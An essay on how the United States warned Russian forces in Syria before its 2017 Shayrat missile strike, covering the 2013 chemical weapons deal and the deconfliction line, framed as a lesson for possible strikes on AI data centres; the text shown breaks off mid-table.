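# How the United States warned Russia before its 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria, and what this means for strikes on AI data centres

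## The Syrian war, chemical weapons and the danger of hitting Russians

In April 2017 and April 2018 the United States fired cruise missiles at Syrian government sites that it linked to chemical weapons. Britain and France joined the second attack. Russian forces were fighting in Syria on the government's side both times, and a missile that killed some of them could have started a fight between the two largest nuclear powers. Neither attack led to one. American commanders had a telephone line to the main Russian base, they chose targets away from Russian personnel, and each time they stopped after one salvo, fired for a single declared purpose.

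The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. Since 2025 some strategists have proposed that states threaten or attack the data centres where rivals train and run AI models, and in March 2026 data centres were attacked in a war for the first time. Whether such strikes could stay small depends a good deal on what kept the Syrian ones small.

### The war and the outside powers

The Syrian civil war grew out of protests against President Bashar al-Assad in 2011. By 2015 Assad's army, with Iranian help, was fighting a shifting set of rebel groups. The United States and its regional partners supported some of them, while others, such as al-Nusra, had ties to al-Qaeda. The Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of eastern Syria, fought nearly every other side. Kurdish-led forces held parts of the north, and Turkey and Israel each had their own enemies in the country.

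The Americans were in Syria to fight the Islamic State. From autumn 2014 they led a coalition that bombed the group, and they later sent in special operations troops. President Barack Obama wanted Assad to leave office but had ruled out joining the civil war to remove him.

Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015 to save Assad. Its force was fairly small. Weiss and Ng (2019), in *Collision Avoidance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, put it at thirty to forty combat aircraft, some twenty helicopters and at most 4,000 to 6,000 ground troops at any one time. They wrote that Moscow also wanted to block American-backed attempts at regime change, suppress radical groups and keep its only military foothold in the region. Most of its early air strikes hit groups other than the Islamic State.

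The United States and Russia had a common enemy in Syria but held opposite views about the government in Damascus. A senior official at a White House briefing in April 2017 said that Russian forces shared Shayrat airfield and many other installations with the Syrian military, and that the two worked together closely even at the tactical level. Anyone planning to strike a Syrian base therefore had to consider whether Russians were there.

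### The 2013 agreement

The United States nearly attacked Assad over chemical weapons two years before the Russian air force arrived in Syria. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin landed in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. In *Barack Obama on Syria*, Obama (2013) said that well over 1,000 people had died. He announced that he had decided the United States should strike Syrian government targets, in an action "limited in duration and scope", and that Congress should vote on it first.

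Obama set out the limits more fully on 10 September, in the *Address to the Nation on the Situation in Syria* (2013). He ruled out ground troops, a long air campaign like those over Libya and Kosovo, and any attempt to remove Assad by force. The proposed strike was meant to deter Assad from using chemical weapons again and reduce his army's ability to do so.

By that evening Russia had proposed that Syria avoid a strike by handing over its chemical weapons. Syria's foreign minister, Walid al-Moallem, accepted "to thwart U.S. aggression", according to MPR News' *Citing Russian plan, Obama calls for delay on Syria vote* (2013). Obama gave part of the credit to the threat of force and asked Congress to postpone its vote. *Landmark U.S.-Russia Deal on Syria a 'Diplomatic Victory'* (Krainova, 2013) reported that Russian officials congratulated themselves on having knocked "the military trump card"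 out of American hands. For Moscow the agreement was a way to protect Assad as well as a disarmament measure, and Syrian cheating would make the attack that Russia had negotiated to prevent an option again.

The American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, settled the terms in Geneva on 14 September. The two countries' ambassadors then sent the text to the United Nations (Churkin and Power (2013), in *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives*). Syria had one week to list its chemical agents and munitions and the places where it stored, made and researched them. It had to destroy its production and mixing equipment by November and everything else by the middle of 2014. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that oversees the global ban, were to have immediate access to any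 site they chose. On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to let the inspectors in, banned making, keeping or transferring such weapons, and called for a progress report every month (United Nations (2013), in *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons*).

The agreement's weak point was enforcement. Kerry and Lavrov had agreed that if Syria broke the terms, the Council should impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force. But in the record of the meeting on the night of the vote, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2013), Lavrov said that the resolution allowed no automatic enforcement and that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved", while Kerry said that the Council "will impose measures" if Syria failed to comply. Lavrov's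 reading was the one that mattered in practice, because Russia has a veto in the Council. To punish a violation over Russian objections, the United States would have to act on its own.

American officials later called Russia the "guarantor" of this agreement. Rex Tillerson, secretary of state in 2017, used the word at a White House briefing on the night of the first strike. He said Russia had undertaken to locate, secure and destroy the weapons, and had been either complicit or incompetent. Tillerson claimed more than the Geneva framework supports, since it does not use the word and gave Russia and the United States the same duties. But his complaint had some basis, because Russia was a guarantor in a looser, political sense. It had brought Assad into the agreement, and its influence in Damascus was the main reason to expect him to comply.

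Syria gave up over 1,000 tons of declared chemical weapons material, according to the American officials who briefed reporters in April 2017. In June 2014 the joint UN and OPCW mission announced that all the declared material had left the country or been destroyed (UN News, 2014). The destruction of the declared weapons was complete by January 2016, according to CNN (2016).

Assad's government had kept some chemical weapons without declaring them, and inspectors could search properly only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024. In May 2026, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and had information on more than 100 suspect locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. Some of the bombs matched those used at Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What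 the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Russia's delegate at the UN urged those who had found the weapons to "cool their ardour", according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria has since destroyed at least 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

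### "We will not hit you" and "we want only this much"

Russia was Syria's patron, meaning the outside power that protected its government, and Syria was Russia's client. An attack on a client can draw in its patron in two ways. The attacker may kill the patron's soldiers by mistake, or the patron may take the attack for the start of a campaign to overthrow the client and intervene to prevent it. The opening missiles of a small punitive strike look much like those of a war for regime change. Russia's leaders also had in mind the recent case of Libya, where NATO began bombing in 2011 under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and within months rebels had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi.

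Each danger calls for its own assurance, meaning a promise, in words or conduct, that force will go no further than stated. The United States could promise Russia that it would not hit Russian personnel, and that its aims were limited and did not include removing Assad. Keeping one promise would not guarantee keeping the other. An American campaign to destroy the Syrian government might have spared every Russian in the country but still deprived Moscow of its client. A strike with modest aims might have killed twenty Russian mechanics because of bad intelligence.

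They also differ in how the other side can check them. Russian officers would know within hours whether they had lost anyone, but they could not confirm from a telephone call between two colonels whether Washington meant to stop.

In 2013 Obama had mostly needed to promise that a strike would be limited, because Russia's air contingent had not yet arrived and there were far fewer Russians to hit. By 2017 the United States also had to promise that it was not targeting Russians. Tillerson made both promises on the night of the strike, saying that the target was "not the Russians" and that nobody should read the strike as a change in American military policy in Syria. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, added that the military had taken great pains to avoid Russian casualties but that there were "no guarantees".

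The promise of limited action was the harder one to believe. At the same briefing, Tillerson said that a political process would eventually lead to Assad's departure. The United States could want Assad gone without intending to remove him by bombing, but Moscow had to trust that it had no such intention.

Another difficulty, already visible in 2013, is that a strike meant to deter must carry a threat of more force, while a promise of limits implies that no more will follow. Obama told Americans that the United States would not remove Assad by force, and said in the same address that neither Assad nor his allies had any interest in "escalation that would lead to his demise". Governments usually reconcile the threat with the promise by saying that they will use more force only if the offence is repeated.

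### Terms

Deconfliction means exchanging just enough information to keep two forces from hitting each other by accident, without agreeing on plans or targets. Coordination means planning together or sharing targets, which the United States said it never did with Russia in Syria. The difference mattered legally because, as Weiss and Ng explain, Congress had banned military cooperation with Russia in the defence act for fiscal year 2015 and renewed the ban every year, later adding that talks to reduce the risk of conflict were allowed. Officials still blurred the two terms. Tillerson said that the military had followed its deconfliction agreements "in coordinating this particular attack". When reporters asked what that meant, they were told that Washington had used the military channel and had "sought no approval from Moscow".

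Pre-notification means telling another state before a strike that it is coming, with or without naming the target. Deconfliction does not always include this, because an officer can tell the other side which airspace to avoid without saying why. The distinction matters for the 2018 strikes, when American and French officials gave different accounts of whether Russia had received a warning.

An attacker has limited aims when it wants one stated result and does not intend a wider war or a change of government. A one-off strike is a single salvo against a fixed list of targets, with no further attack planned unless the offence is repeated. This form of attack fits limited aims best, though an observer can be sure a strike was a one-off only some time after it ends.

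A costly signal is an act that a state with wider aims would be less willing to take, and is therefore evidence of limited aims. Calling a strike limited is weak evidence, because a government planning a long war would call it that too. Warning the Russians is stronger evidence, because it gives up surprise. The warning may reach the Syrians, who can then move their aircraft, and this would hurt an attacker who means to destroy the Syrian air force much more than one who means to punish a single crime.

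As an invented example, suppose Russian officers think a limited strike and a war of overthrow equally likely. A speech that both kinds of attacker are equally likely to give should not change their estimate. But if an attacker planning a limited strike would give a warning 80% of the time, and one planning a war of overthrow only 20% of the time, then after a warning the officers should think a limited strike four times as likely as a war of overthrow. A warning can therefore serve both promises, because it gets Russians out of the way and is also evidence of what the attacker wants.

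### The two strikes

The first strike came on 7 April 2017, Syrian time, when the United States attacked Shayrat airfield in response to a sarin attack on 4 April on Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held town in Idlib province in the north-west. The second came on 14 April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites that they tied to the chemical weapons programme, following an attack on 7 April on Douma, a town just outside Damascus. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) identifies the weapon used in Douma as chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that removing stockpiles could not have put out of Assad's reach.

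## How US and Russian forces in Syria talked to each other, 2015 to 2016

Russia gave the first pre-notification between the two powers in Syria. On 30 September 2015, about an hour before its first air strikes, it gave the Americans a vague "heads-up" that infuriated US defence officials, according to an AFP report in The Jordan Times, *Russia, United States sign 'memorandum' on air safety over Syria* (2015). The notice was of little use to pilots who needed to know which airspace to leave. Weiss and Ng recount that at about the same time, a three-star Russian general walked into the US defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that American aircraft stop flying over Syria.

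The Pentagon did not intend to slow its campaign against the Islamic State, so US and Russian aircraft were soon flying over Syria with no agreed rules. In the first weeks of October, Russian aircraft twice passed very close to coalition aircraft, once within 500 feet. By then Russia had asked for deconfliction talks.

### The memorandum of October 2015

The two defence ministries signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 October 2015, and it took effect that day. The Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Memorandum of Understanding* lists its terms. Aircrews would behave professionally at all times and use specified radio frequencies, the two militaries would open a communication line on the ground, and a working group would deal with problems. Weiss and Ng describe the aim as keeping aircraft from flying at the same height in the same place and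 keeping each side from bombing the other's allies. Anatoly Antonov, Russia's deputy defence minister, said that the rules also covered drones and that the Americans had promised to pass them on to the rest of their coalition, according to Interfax's *Communication, mutual aid channels to be established* (2015).

Cook also said that the two sides would not share intelligence or information about targets, or set up zones of cooperation. He added that negotiating the memorandum did not amount to supporting Russia's policy in Syria.

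Antonov described the same document more warmly, as a "cooperation mechanism" that included mutual help in critical situations, and said Russia was ready to broaden and deepen its work with the United States. But before the signing, Russia had asked the Americans to help recover its aircrew if a plane went down, and they had refused. Lieutenant General Charles Brown, who oversaw the American air war against the Islamic State, said the United States had just enough rescue teams for itself, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

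Neither government published the text, and both agreed to keep the substance of their later talks private as well. In early 2017 General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, declined to describe a meeting with his Russian counterpart because he wanted to avoid "politicization", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dunford: Talks With Russia Focus on Deconfliction*. The difference between Cook's account and Antonov's gives some idea of what he meant. Moscow wanted the world to see a partnership where Washington wanted it to see an air traffic arrangement, and either could have quoted a published text in support. But secrecy also meant that when one side later accused the other of breaking the rules, nobody outside the two militaries could check.

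### Four levels of contact

The deconfliction line connected the coalition's air operations centre at Al Udeid air base in Qatar to the Russian air base at Khmeimim. Mid-level officers ran it around the clock. Generals were also using it by May 2017, according to RFE/RL's *U.S., Russian Generals Communicating More To Avoid Mishaps In Syria* (2017).

The American general commanding the coalition could also speak to the general commanding Russia's forces in Syria. At first he had no separate equipment for these calls. Robert Hamilton, an army colonel who set up a second cell for ground operations in the summer of 2017, recalled in the Stanley Center's *The Weirdest War* (2022) that the calls went through Al Udeid, where a Russian speaker from the cell there interpreted by phone. The commander could not see the interpreter's face, or mute the call to ask what the Russian general had meant.

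In Washington, the Joint Staff's director for strategic plans and policy, a three-star general, spoke by video conference with a counterpart on the Russian General Staff. Pentagon civilians also took part. Elissa Slotkin, an assistant secretary of defence, co-chaired one conference on 31 March 2016, according to DoD News' *U.S., Russian Officials Continue Dialogue on Syrian Airspace* (2016). The Pentagon kept the agenda narrow. It said in a statement about another conference (copy held by Syrian Memory) that the meeting was only for flight safety and that diplomats would discuss that year's ceasefire elsewhere.

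The most senior contact was between Dunford and General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff. The Obama administration had meant to keep all contact at the middle ranks, but did so for only about a month. In November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian Su-24 near its border with Syria. Dunford contacted Gerasimov to prevent retaliation and told him that the United States would do whatever was necessary to defend itself. Weiss and Ng credit this with deterring rash Russian moves against coalition aircraft in the following weeks. They may be right, but the only visible evidence is that Russia made no such moves. The two men did not discuss Syria face to face until February 2017, because Washington had restricted senior military contacts after Russia annexed Crimea.

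Politicians mostly stayed out of these channels. Ash Carter, the US defence secretary, rebuffed his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, who tried to phone him about a joint campaign. Weiss and Ng report that people in the US government still worried that the two countries' leaders had no tested way to talk in a crisis.

### An ordinary call

The telephone for the line at Al Udeid was a black plastic model from the 1990s, according to The Washington Times (2017). When Reuters visited the station in August 2017, two linguists, both native Russian speakers, handled conversations with Russian commanders. Officials told Reuters that there were then 10 to 12 calls a day, according to VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*. By October there were 15 to 20 a day, because the two campaigns were closing in on the same strip of eastern Syria.

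Some calls were scheduled. At other times, the side planning an operation called the other. Major General David Nahom, a commander at Al Udeid, said the Russians would call to announce a strike on a particular place and ask, "do you have any friendlies on the ground there?" On the ground-operations line, a senior officer would start the call and linguists would put it on speakerphone and translate, according to Proto Thema's *How one phone line keeps US & Russia from fighting in Syria* (2017). One of the American linguists compared the conversations to talking to a "distant cousin". The Russians had only just added English speakers at their end.

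So a caller would give a place, a time and perhaps a height, and ask whether anyone was in the way. He would not say what the target was, how his side had found it or what it planned to do next. But even from an ordinary answer by the US side, such as "Yes, we have people there", the Russians would learn where those people were, and the Russians were fighting beside a government that might want to bomb them.

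This was probably one reason the United States would not give Russia a general list of places not to bomb. Putin complained in mid-October 2015 that Russia had asked the United States for terrorist targets and received none, and had then asked, "where shouldn't we be bombing?", and again received no response. But such a list would have shown Russia where the American-backed opposition was, and Russia was already bombing other members of that opposition.

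### The ban on cooperation

American officers also had a legal reason to say little. After Russia seized Crimea, Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2015 to ban spending on military cooperation with Russia. Lamborn's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 114-14*, a version of the ban that a Colorado congressman proposed for the following year's act, has the same general form. It bars the Pentagon from spending money on "bilateral military-to-military cooperation" with Russia until the secretary of defence certifies to Congress that Russia has ended its occupation of Ukrainian territory and its aggression there.

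Nobody expected to sign that certificate, but the secretary could instead waive the ban. According to a 2018 article in Just Security, a site on national security law, he only had to find that the cooperation was in the national security interest and send Congress a notice and a report. Congress had no vote on the waiver, and there was no waiting period.

The law therefore shaped what officers said more than it limited what a determined administration could do. It gave them a strong reason to describe every contact as a safety measure and none as cooperation. Dunford did this in 2017, when he said that the law allowed him to reduce the risk of miscalculation and keep lines open for a crisis, but nothing further. The law also gave the defence secretary a veto. In 2016 Kerry negotiated a plan for the two militaries to share targeting data and run a joint centre against al-Nusra. This would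 have been coordination by any definition, so it would have needed a waiver signed by Carter, the defence secretary, whose Pentagon opposed the plan.

### Al-Tanf, June 2016

Al-Tanf is a desert outpost where Syria, Iraq and Jordan meet. In June 2016 it housed the New Syrian Army, a small rebel unit that the United States had trained to fight the Islamic State and told to avoid Assad's troops. On 16 June Russian aircraft dropped cluster bombs on the outpost. About twenty British soldiers had left a day earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Bombed Base Used By U.S. in Syria*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

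American officers immediately used the deconfliction line to tell the Russians whose base they had attacked, and the US military sent two F/A-18 fighters. The Russians attacked again about ninety minutes after the warning. They came back when the fighters left to refuel, a defence official told Military Times (*Russia's attack on U.S.-backed rebels in Syria puzzles, frustrates the Pentagon*, 2016). The crew of a US surveillance aircraft tried to reach the Russian pilots on the emergency frequencies agreed for this purpose, but the pilots ignored them. The two attacks killed four people, according to American officials and rebel leaders.

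It is unclear how far the warning travelled. The official who spoke to Military Times said the Russians did not immediately respond on the agreed channels, while the Journal's sources said the Americans had informed their counterparts. Carter complained the next day that the line "wasn't professionally used", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Strikes US-Backed Rebels in Syria*. An officer at Khmeimim may have taken the message and failed to get it to the squadron, but ninety minutes was a long time in which to pass it on, and a delay at headquarters does not explain why pilots ignored a direct radio call.

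More likely, some Russian commander knew and went ahead. American officials told the Journal that Moscow was using the attack to push Obama into closer military cooperation, and a Russian embassy spokesman, asked about the bombing, replied that "better coordination" would help fight terrorism. Hamilton, who dealt with the same headquarters a year later, came to think that the Russian military created danger on purpose to stop the Americans from doing something or to force a conversation. If the aim at al-Tanf was to force a conversation, it succeeded, because two days after the bombing the two sides met by video over the three-star channel in what Cook called an "extraordinary session", according to DoD News' *DoD Officials Express Strong Concerns Over Russian Airstrikes in Syria* (2016).

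The Russians offered no explanation there or in the following week, but they said they intended not to strike the al-Tanf area again. In July their aircraft hit a nearby camp used by the families of CIA-backed fighters.

If the Russians bombed al-Tanf the first time because they had bad information, the telephone call gave them better information and an hour and a half to use it. If an air force intends to bomb a target, a call only removes its excuse that the strike was a mistake. By the American official's account, the two fighters were more effective than the call, because the Russians stayed away while the fighters were overhead.

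### Deir ez-Zor, September 2016

Three months later, on 17 September, aircraft from the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia mistakenly attacked men near the eastern city of Deir ez-Zor who were more likely than not fighting for the Syrian government. The planners had thought it was an Islamic State position. The men there wore no recognisable uniforms, and the planners saw no flags.

The coalition had told the Russians about this strike in advance. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Coalition halts airstrike in progress against possible Syrian military position* (2016) that such contact was not uncommon, and was a "professional courtesy" that the memorandum did not require. Military officials later told CNN (2016) that informing Russia of the intended targets had been unprecedented. Both accounts can be true if officers at Al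 Udeid often talked to the Russians about airspace but had not previously told them the targets.

Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the US investigation, said the location the Americans gave the Russians was "off by several kilometers". According to the redacted summary of his report, quoted in World Beyond War's *US strikes on Syrian troops*, the Americans told the Russians that the targets were nine kilometres south of the city's airfield, when they were three and six kilometres from it. "Had we told them accurately, they would have warned us," Coe said.

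After the bombing began, a Russian officer called Al Udeid and asked for his usual contact, who was not available. Another American offered to take a message, but the Russian hung up, intending to try again later. When he called back, the contact was still unavailable, and this time he waited on hold. The contact then came to the phone and heard that the coalition was bombing Syrian troops, and the coalition stopped immediately.

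Coe found that the bombing continued for 27 minutes after the first Russian call. CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) attributes the delay to Russian officials waiting to speak to someone they knew. Fifteen of the attack's 32 strikes fell during those 27 minutes. Coe's team could confirm only 15 deaths from video but believed the true number was higher. According to Pellerin, in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*, Russia reported 62 deaths and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counted 84.

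Seventeen of the 32 strikes had landed before the caller first telephoned, so taking his message without putting him on hold could have prevented at most the other 15. Correct coordinates beforehand might have prevented all 32. There was another chance shortly before the raid, when someone called out a possible flag in the target area, but no one acknowledged it. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, noted this from the same investigation.

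The attack at Deir ez-Zor was probably an accident, although the article that World Beyond War republished treats the bad coordinates as a sign that it was deliberate. The Americans told Russia, Syria's ally, about the strike, and broke it off when Russia first told them clearly what they were hitting. If they had wanted to kill Syrian soldiers, they would probably have done neither. A call could stop the bombing because both sides wanted it to stop once they understood what was happening, whereas no call had stopped the bombing at al-Tanf. The remaining problem was office procedure, which the Americans fixed quickly. By the time Coe briefed reporters in November, they had changed the routine so that urgent information would go to whoever was available.

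Phone calls on either line could not repair the political damage. Kerry's ceasefire was five days old when the bombs fell, and the joint targeting centre was to be set up if the ceasefire held for a week. The Syrian army, which had already broken the ceasefire, declared it over on 19 September. An air attack on an aid convoy, reportedly by Russian aircraft, then ended the diplomacy.

That autumn Major General Igor Konashenkov, the Russian Defence Ministry's spokesman, said that if Russian S-300 air defence crews in Syria fired to protect Syrian troops from a deliberate US attack, they would have no time to use the line first, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Cook answered that the line had so far reduced the risk to both sides' aircrews. In later disputes Moscow announced more than once that it was suspending the memorandum, but according to Weiss and Ng the line never shut down.

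## April 2017: the strike on Shayrat airfield

Until April 2017, American officers had used the deconfliction line to discuss attacks on the Islamic State. American forces had bombed Syrian troops at Deir ez-Zor, but probably by mistake. On 6 April, Washington time, American officers used the line to tell the Russians that the United States was about to attack a Syrian air base where Russians were living.

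### From order to impact

President Donald Trump asked his defence secretary, Jim Mattis, for military options on 5 April, the day after the sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun. At the White House briefing on the night of the strike, McMaster said Trump had considered three options and told his advisers to develop two of them. The Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's cruise missile strike on Syria* described a "Goldilocks" choice between one plan that was too small, one that was too big and one that was just right.

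By the afternoon of 6 April, Trump was at his Florida resort for a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. His advisers recommended cruise missiles, because Syria had recently acquired better Russian-made air defences that could have shot down American pilots. Trump approved the plan at 4:30 pm. The order went through Central Command to two destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean, the USS Porter and the USS Ross, whose crews had already loaded the target coordinates. Defense News, reporting a Pentagon briefing the next day, put the launch at 7:40 pm and impact at 8:40 pm. At least one missile failed, and the crews fired replacements. The first missiles circled until the rest were in the air, so that all 59 would arrive close together.

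| Washington, 6 April | Syria | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| During the day | Evening of 6 April | American officers spoke to the Russians several times |
| About 4:00 pm | 11:00 pm | Trump's advisers presented the options |
| 4:30 pm | 11:30 pm | Trump gave the order |
| 7:40 pm | 2:40 am, 7 April | The destroyers began firing |
| 8:40 pm | 3:40 am | The missiles hit Shayrat |
| 10:18 pm | 5:18 am | Tillerson and McMaster briefed reporters |

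The Pentagon's written statement said the missiles hit at 4:40 am Syrian time, which is an hour too late. Washington and Syria were both on summer time, with Syria seven hours ahead, so the missiles landed at 3:40 am in Syria, or 8:40 pm in Washington. Captain Jeff Davis, the spokesman named on the statement, gave reporters the correct time that evening, according to BuzzFeed News' *The US Launched Airstrikes Against Syria To Punish It For Using Chemical Weapons*.

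The Russian figures also fit 3:40. Konashenkov, the Defence Ministry spokesman, told TASS (2017) that Russian radar had recorded the attack between 3:42 and 3:56 Moscow time, which is the same as Syrian time in summer. He called these the launch times, but the destroyers had started firing an hour earlier, so the radar had more likely recorded the missiles arriving.

### How much notice Russia had

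Bergengruen and Kumar reported in *Inside the breakneck '72-hour evolution' that led Trump to order Syria strike* that American officials confirmed they had warned Russia but refused to say how long before the strike. McDermott (2017) wrote in *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, that the warning came two hours before the strike according to Russian reports and one hour before according to American reports.

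These could be two descriptions of the same call. The missiles were in the air for about an hour, so a call at 6:40 pm in Washington would have come one hour before the launch and two hours before the impact. The Russian reports that McDermott summarised put the launch at 3:40 am Moscow time, which was actually the time of impact. Two hours before that was 6:40 pm in Washington. But neither government has published the time of the call, and American reporters may have counted back from the impact instead of the launch. In that case, the Russians were told just as the missiles were leaving the ships.

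The Washington Examiner, citing two senior military officials, reported that the United States warned Russia between Trump's order and the launch. That would have given the Russians between one hour and a little over four hours before impact.

The Russians may have had hints sooner. Davis said that American officers had talked to them several times during the day, but he would not describe the conversations. Michigan Public's *Trump Orders Syria Airstrikes After 'Assad Choked Out The Lives' Of Civilians* (2017) reports that officials told NPR the conversations had included a warning that this base would be a target. The warning was unusual because callers on the line did not normally name a target.

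McMaster said the purpose was to reduce the chances of Russian casualties. The officials who briefed the Pentagon press corps the next day also said they did not want the Russians to "read the attack" wrong. Russia had a naval base at Tartus, and McDermott cites a Russian military writer who thought the missiles might have crossed the coast close to it. Without a warning, an officer there who saw dozens of cruise missiles coming in from the sea might well have thought they were aimed at the base.

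### Tillerson's denial

At the briefing that night a reporter asked whether Tillerson or Trump had spoken to Putin before the attack. Tillerson said there had been "no discussions or prior contacts" with Moscow, and none since. Two reporters asked how this fitted with following the deconfliction rules. He then said he had meant contacts with Putin and the Russian government. He said American and Russian commanders in Syria could reach each other at any hour about any operation that might bring their forces into conflict.

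So by "Moscow" Tillerson meant the Kremlin. On that reading his denial was accurate, and it matched how the two countries had used the line since 2015: soldiers talked, and politicians mostly stayed out. The denial would have been false if he had meant Russia in general. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said at a press conference on 11 April that his officers had used the line on the night of the strike both for "prenotifications" and to talk to the Russians immediately afterwards (CNN, 2017). The narrow wording probably suited the White House too, since the FBI and Congress were investigating Russian interference in the election that Trump had won.

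The drawback of keeping politicians out was that the Kremlin might not learn the attack's limits in advance. The Russian officers in Syria knew which base to avoid, but by Tillerson's account no American politician had told the Kremlin how far the attack would go. Unless someone at Al Udeid had passed the message on by telephone, Putin had to learn from public statements, after the missiles had landed, that the United States planned no further strikes.

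### The 59 targets, and what the missiles spared

The Pentagon listed the targets as aircraft, hardened shelters, fuel and supply stores, ammunition bunkers, air defence systems and radars. Each missile had its own aim point. Votel said his forces had not deliberately aimed at people. Officials at the next day's briefing added that the base was in an isolated area and that US forces had struck before dawn to reduce the risk to civilians (Ferdinando, 2017, *U.S. Strike Designed to Deter Assad Regime's Use of Chemical Weapons*).

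The planners thought there were up to 100 Russians at Shayrat. Their troops, helicopters and other facilities were at the north end of the base, and Davis said the Americans had deliberately left that area alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. missile strike in Syria dashes hope of improving ties with Russia* (2017). The official reason was that Russia was not the enemy. But avoiding one end of the base could not guarantee that no Russian would die. BuzzFeed News cited an analysis by IHS Jane's, a defence publisher, which found that at least a dozen Russian attack helicopters had been operating from Shayrat in 2016 and that Russian and Syrian forces seemed to live and work in close quarters. A Russian mechanic could have been in a Syrian hangar when the missiles hit, so the telephone call mattered as well as the choice of targets.

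The Americans also avoided a building where they suspected Syria kept sarin. McMaster explained that they did not want to release the gas and endanger civilians "or anyone else". It is hard to tell how strongly they suspected this. The Pentagon's statement said that Syria had used Shayrat to store chemical weapons, but an official at the next day's briefing said that the United States had not been tracking it as an active chemical site. Intelligence officers told the Los Angeles Times that they did not know whether any nerve agent was there, or how much.

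The United States struck Shayrat to punish the use of chemical weapons, not to destroy the stockpile. It chose the airfield because, by its account, the aircraft that bombed Khan Sheikhoun had taken off from there. The strike left alone the one building at the base thought to hold chemical weapons.

The runway, about 10,000 feet long, was the most controversial omission. The officials said hitting it did not fit the "proportionality" they wanted and would have wasted a Tomahawk. Colonel John Thomas, Central Command's spokesman, said closing the airfield had not been the goal and would have required other weapons, according to The Washington Times (2017). Mattis dismissed the question, calling the use of the runway "of idle military interest" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Mattis: Syria 'ill-advised' to use chemical weapons ever again*. On the night of the strike, BuzzFeed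 News reported that Davis had listed runways among the targets. By the next day, the Pentagon and the Russian Defence Ministry agreed that the runway was intact.

Senator John McCain thought this was a mistake. He said the United States should have cratered the runways at Shayrat and perhaps struck all six airfields that Assad's air force was using, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tillerson prepares for big Russia test this week*. He also pointed out that chemical weapons had caused only a very small share of the Syrian deaths in the war. His plan would have protected more civilians from ordinary bombs, but it would also have looked much more like the start of a war against the Syrian government.

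### A single purpose, with a condition attached

Trump said that night that he had acted to "prevent and deter the spread and use of deadly chemical weapons". An official at the next day's briefing said that the Pentagon had judged proportionality by how much force would deter Assad from using them again. Mattis told reporters on 11 April that the strike had a "singular" purpose and was "not a harbinger" of a change in the American campaign in Syria. Asked why the United States had launched missiles over gas but not over barrel bombs, he replied that there was a limit to what it could do, and that it was not entering the civil war. He also said that he had no authority to strike Syria pre-emptively if he learned that another chemical attack was coming.

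According to Bergengruen and Kumar, the White House also privately assured leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the strike was a one-off, and told allies that it was not starting a long air campaign. Britain's defence secretary, Michael Fallon, repeated that in public.

Other statements left open the possibility of more strikes. "We are done until another decision is made," an American official told BuzzFeed News. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said on 10 April that the United States would consider further action if "those actions were to continue". Mattis said that Syria would pay "a very, very stiff price" for using chemical weapons again.

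The condition for another strike was vague. When a reporter asked whether a barrel bomb filled with chlorine counted, Mattis answered that "chemical weapons are chemical weapons", and he was no clearer when another reporter pressed him. At the same press conference he agreed that Syria had used chlorine before. If chlorine counted, Assad's forces had for years been doing what would now bring another strike, so the American promise to stop was worth less to Moscow than it sounded.

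McMaster had a similar difficulty with the size of the attack, which was supposed to impress Assad while showing the Russians how much it had spared. He said the missiles were not meant to destroy every site connected with chemical weapons, and that Assad could still commit mass murder from other places. But he also insisted that this was "not a small strike", and that it was the first direct American military action against Assad's government or his father's.

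Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, made the promise harder to believe. She said on CNN that weekend that regime change was "something that we think is going to happen", because every party would come to see that Assad could not lead Syria. This was a prediction, and Tillerson said on another channel that the Islamic State was still the first priority. But the Russians already had earlier wars in mind. The day before the missiles landed, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Vladimir Safronkov, had warned against an attack, telling reporters to "look at Iraq, look at Libya", according to Geo News' *Syria was warned of US strike threat* (2017).

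### What the warning cost

A Syrian military source told the news agency AFP that the armed forces learned of the threat hours before the strike and moved some aircraft out of Shayrat, Geo News reported. He did not say who had warned them. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst quoted in RUSI's *US and Russia clash over Trump's strike on Syria* (2017), thought the Russians would have passed any warning to the Syrian air force immediately. That is likely, although Trump's public hints at military action the day before the strike may also have alerted Syria.

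The two sides' accounts of the damage were far apart.

| | Pentagon | Russian Defence Ministry |
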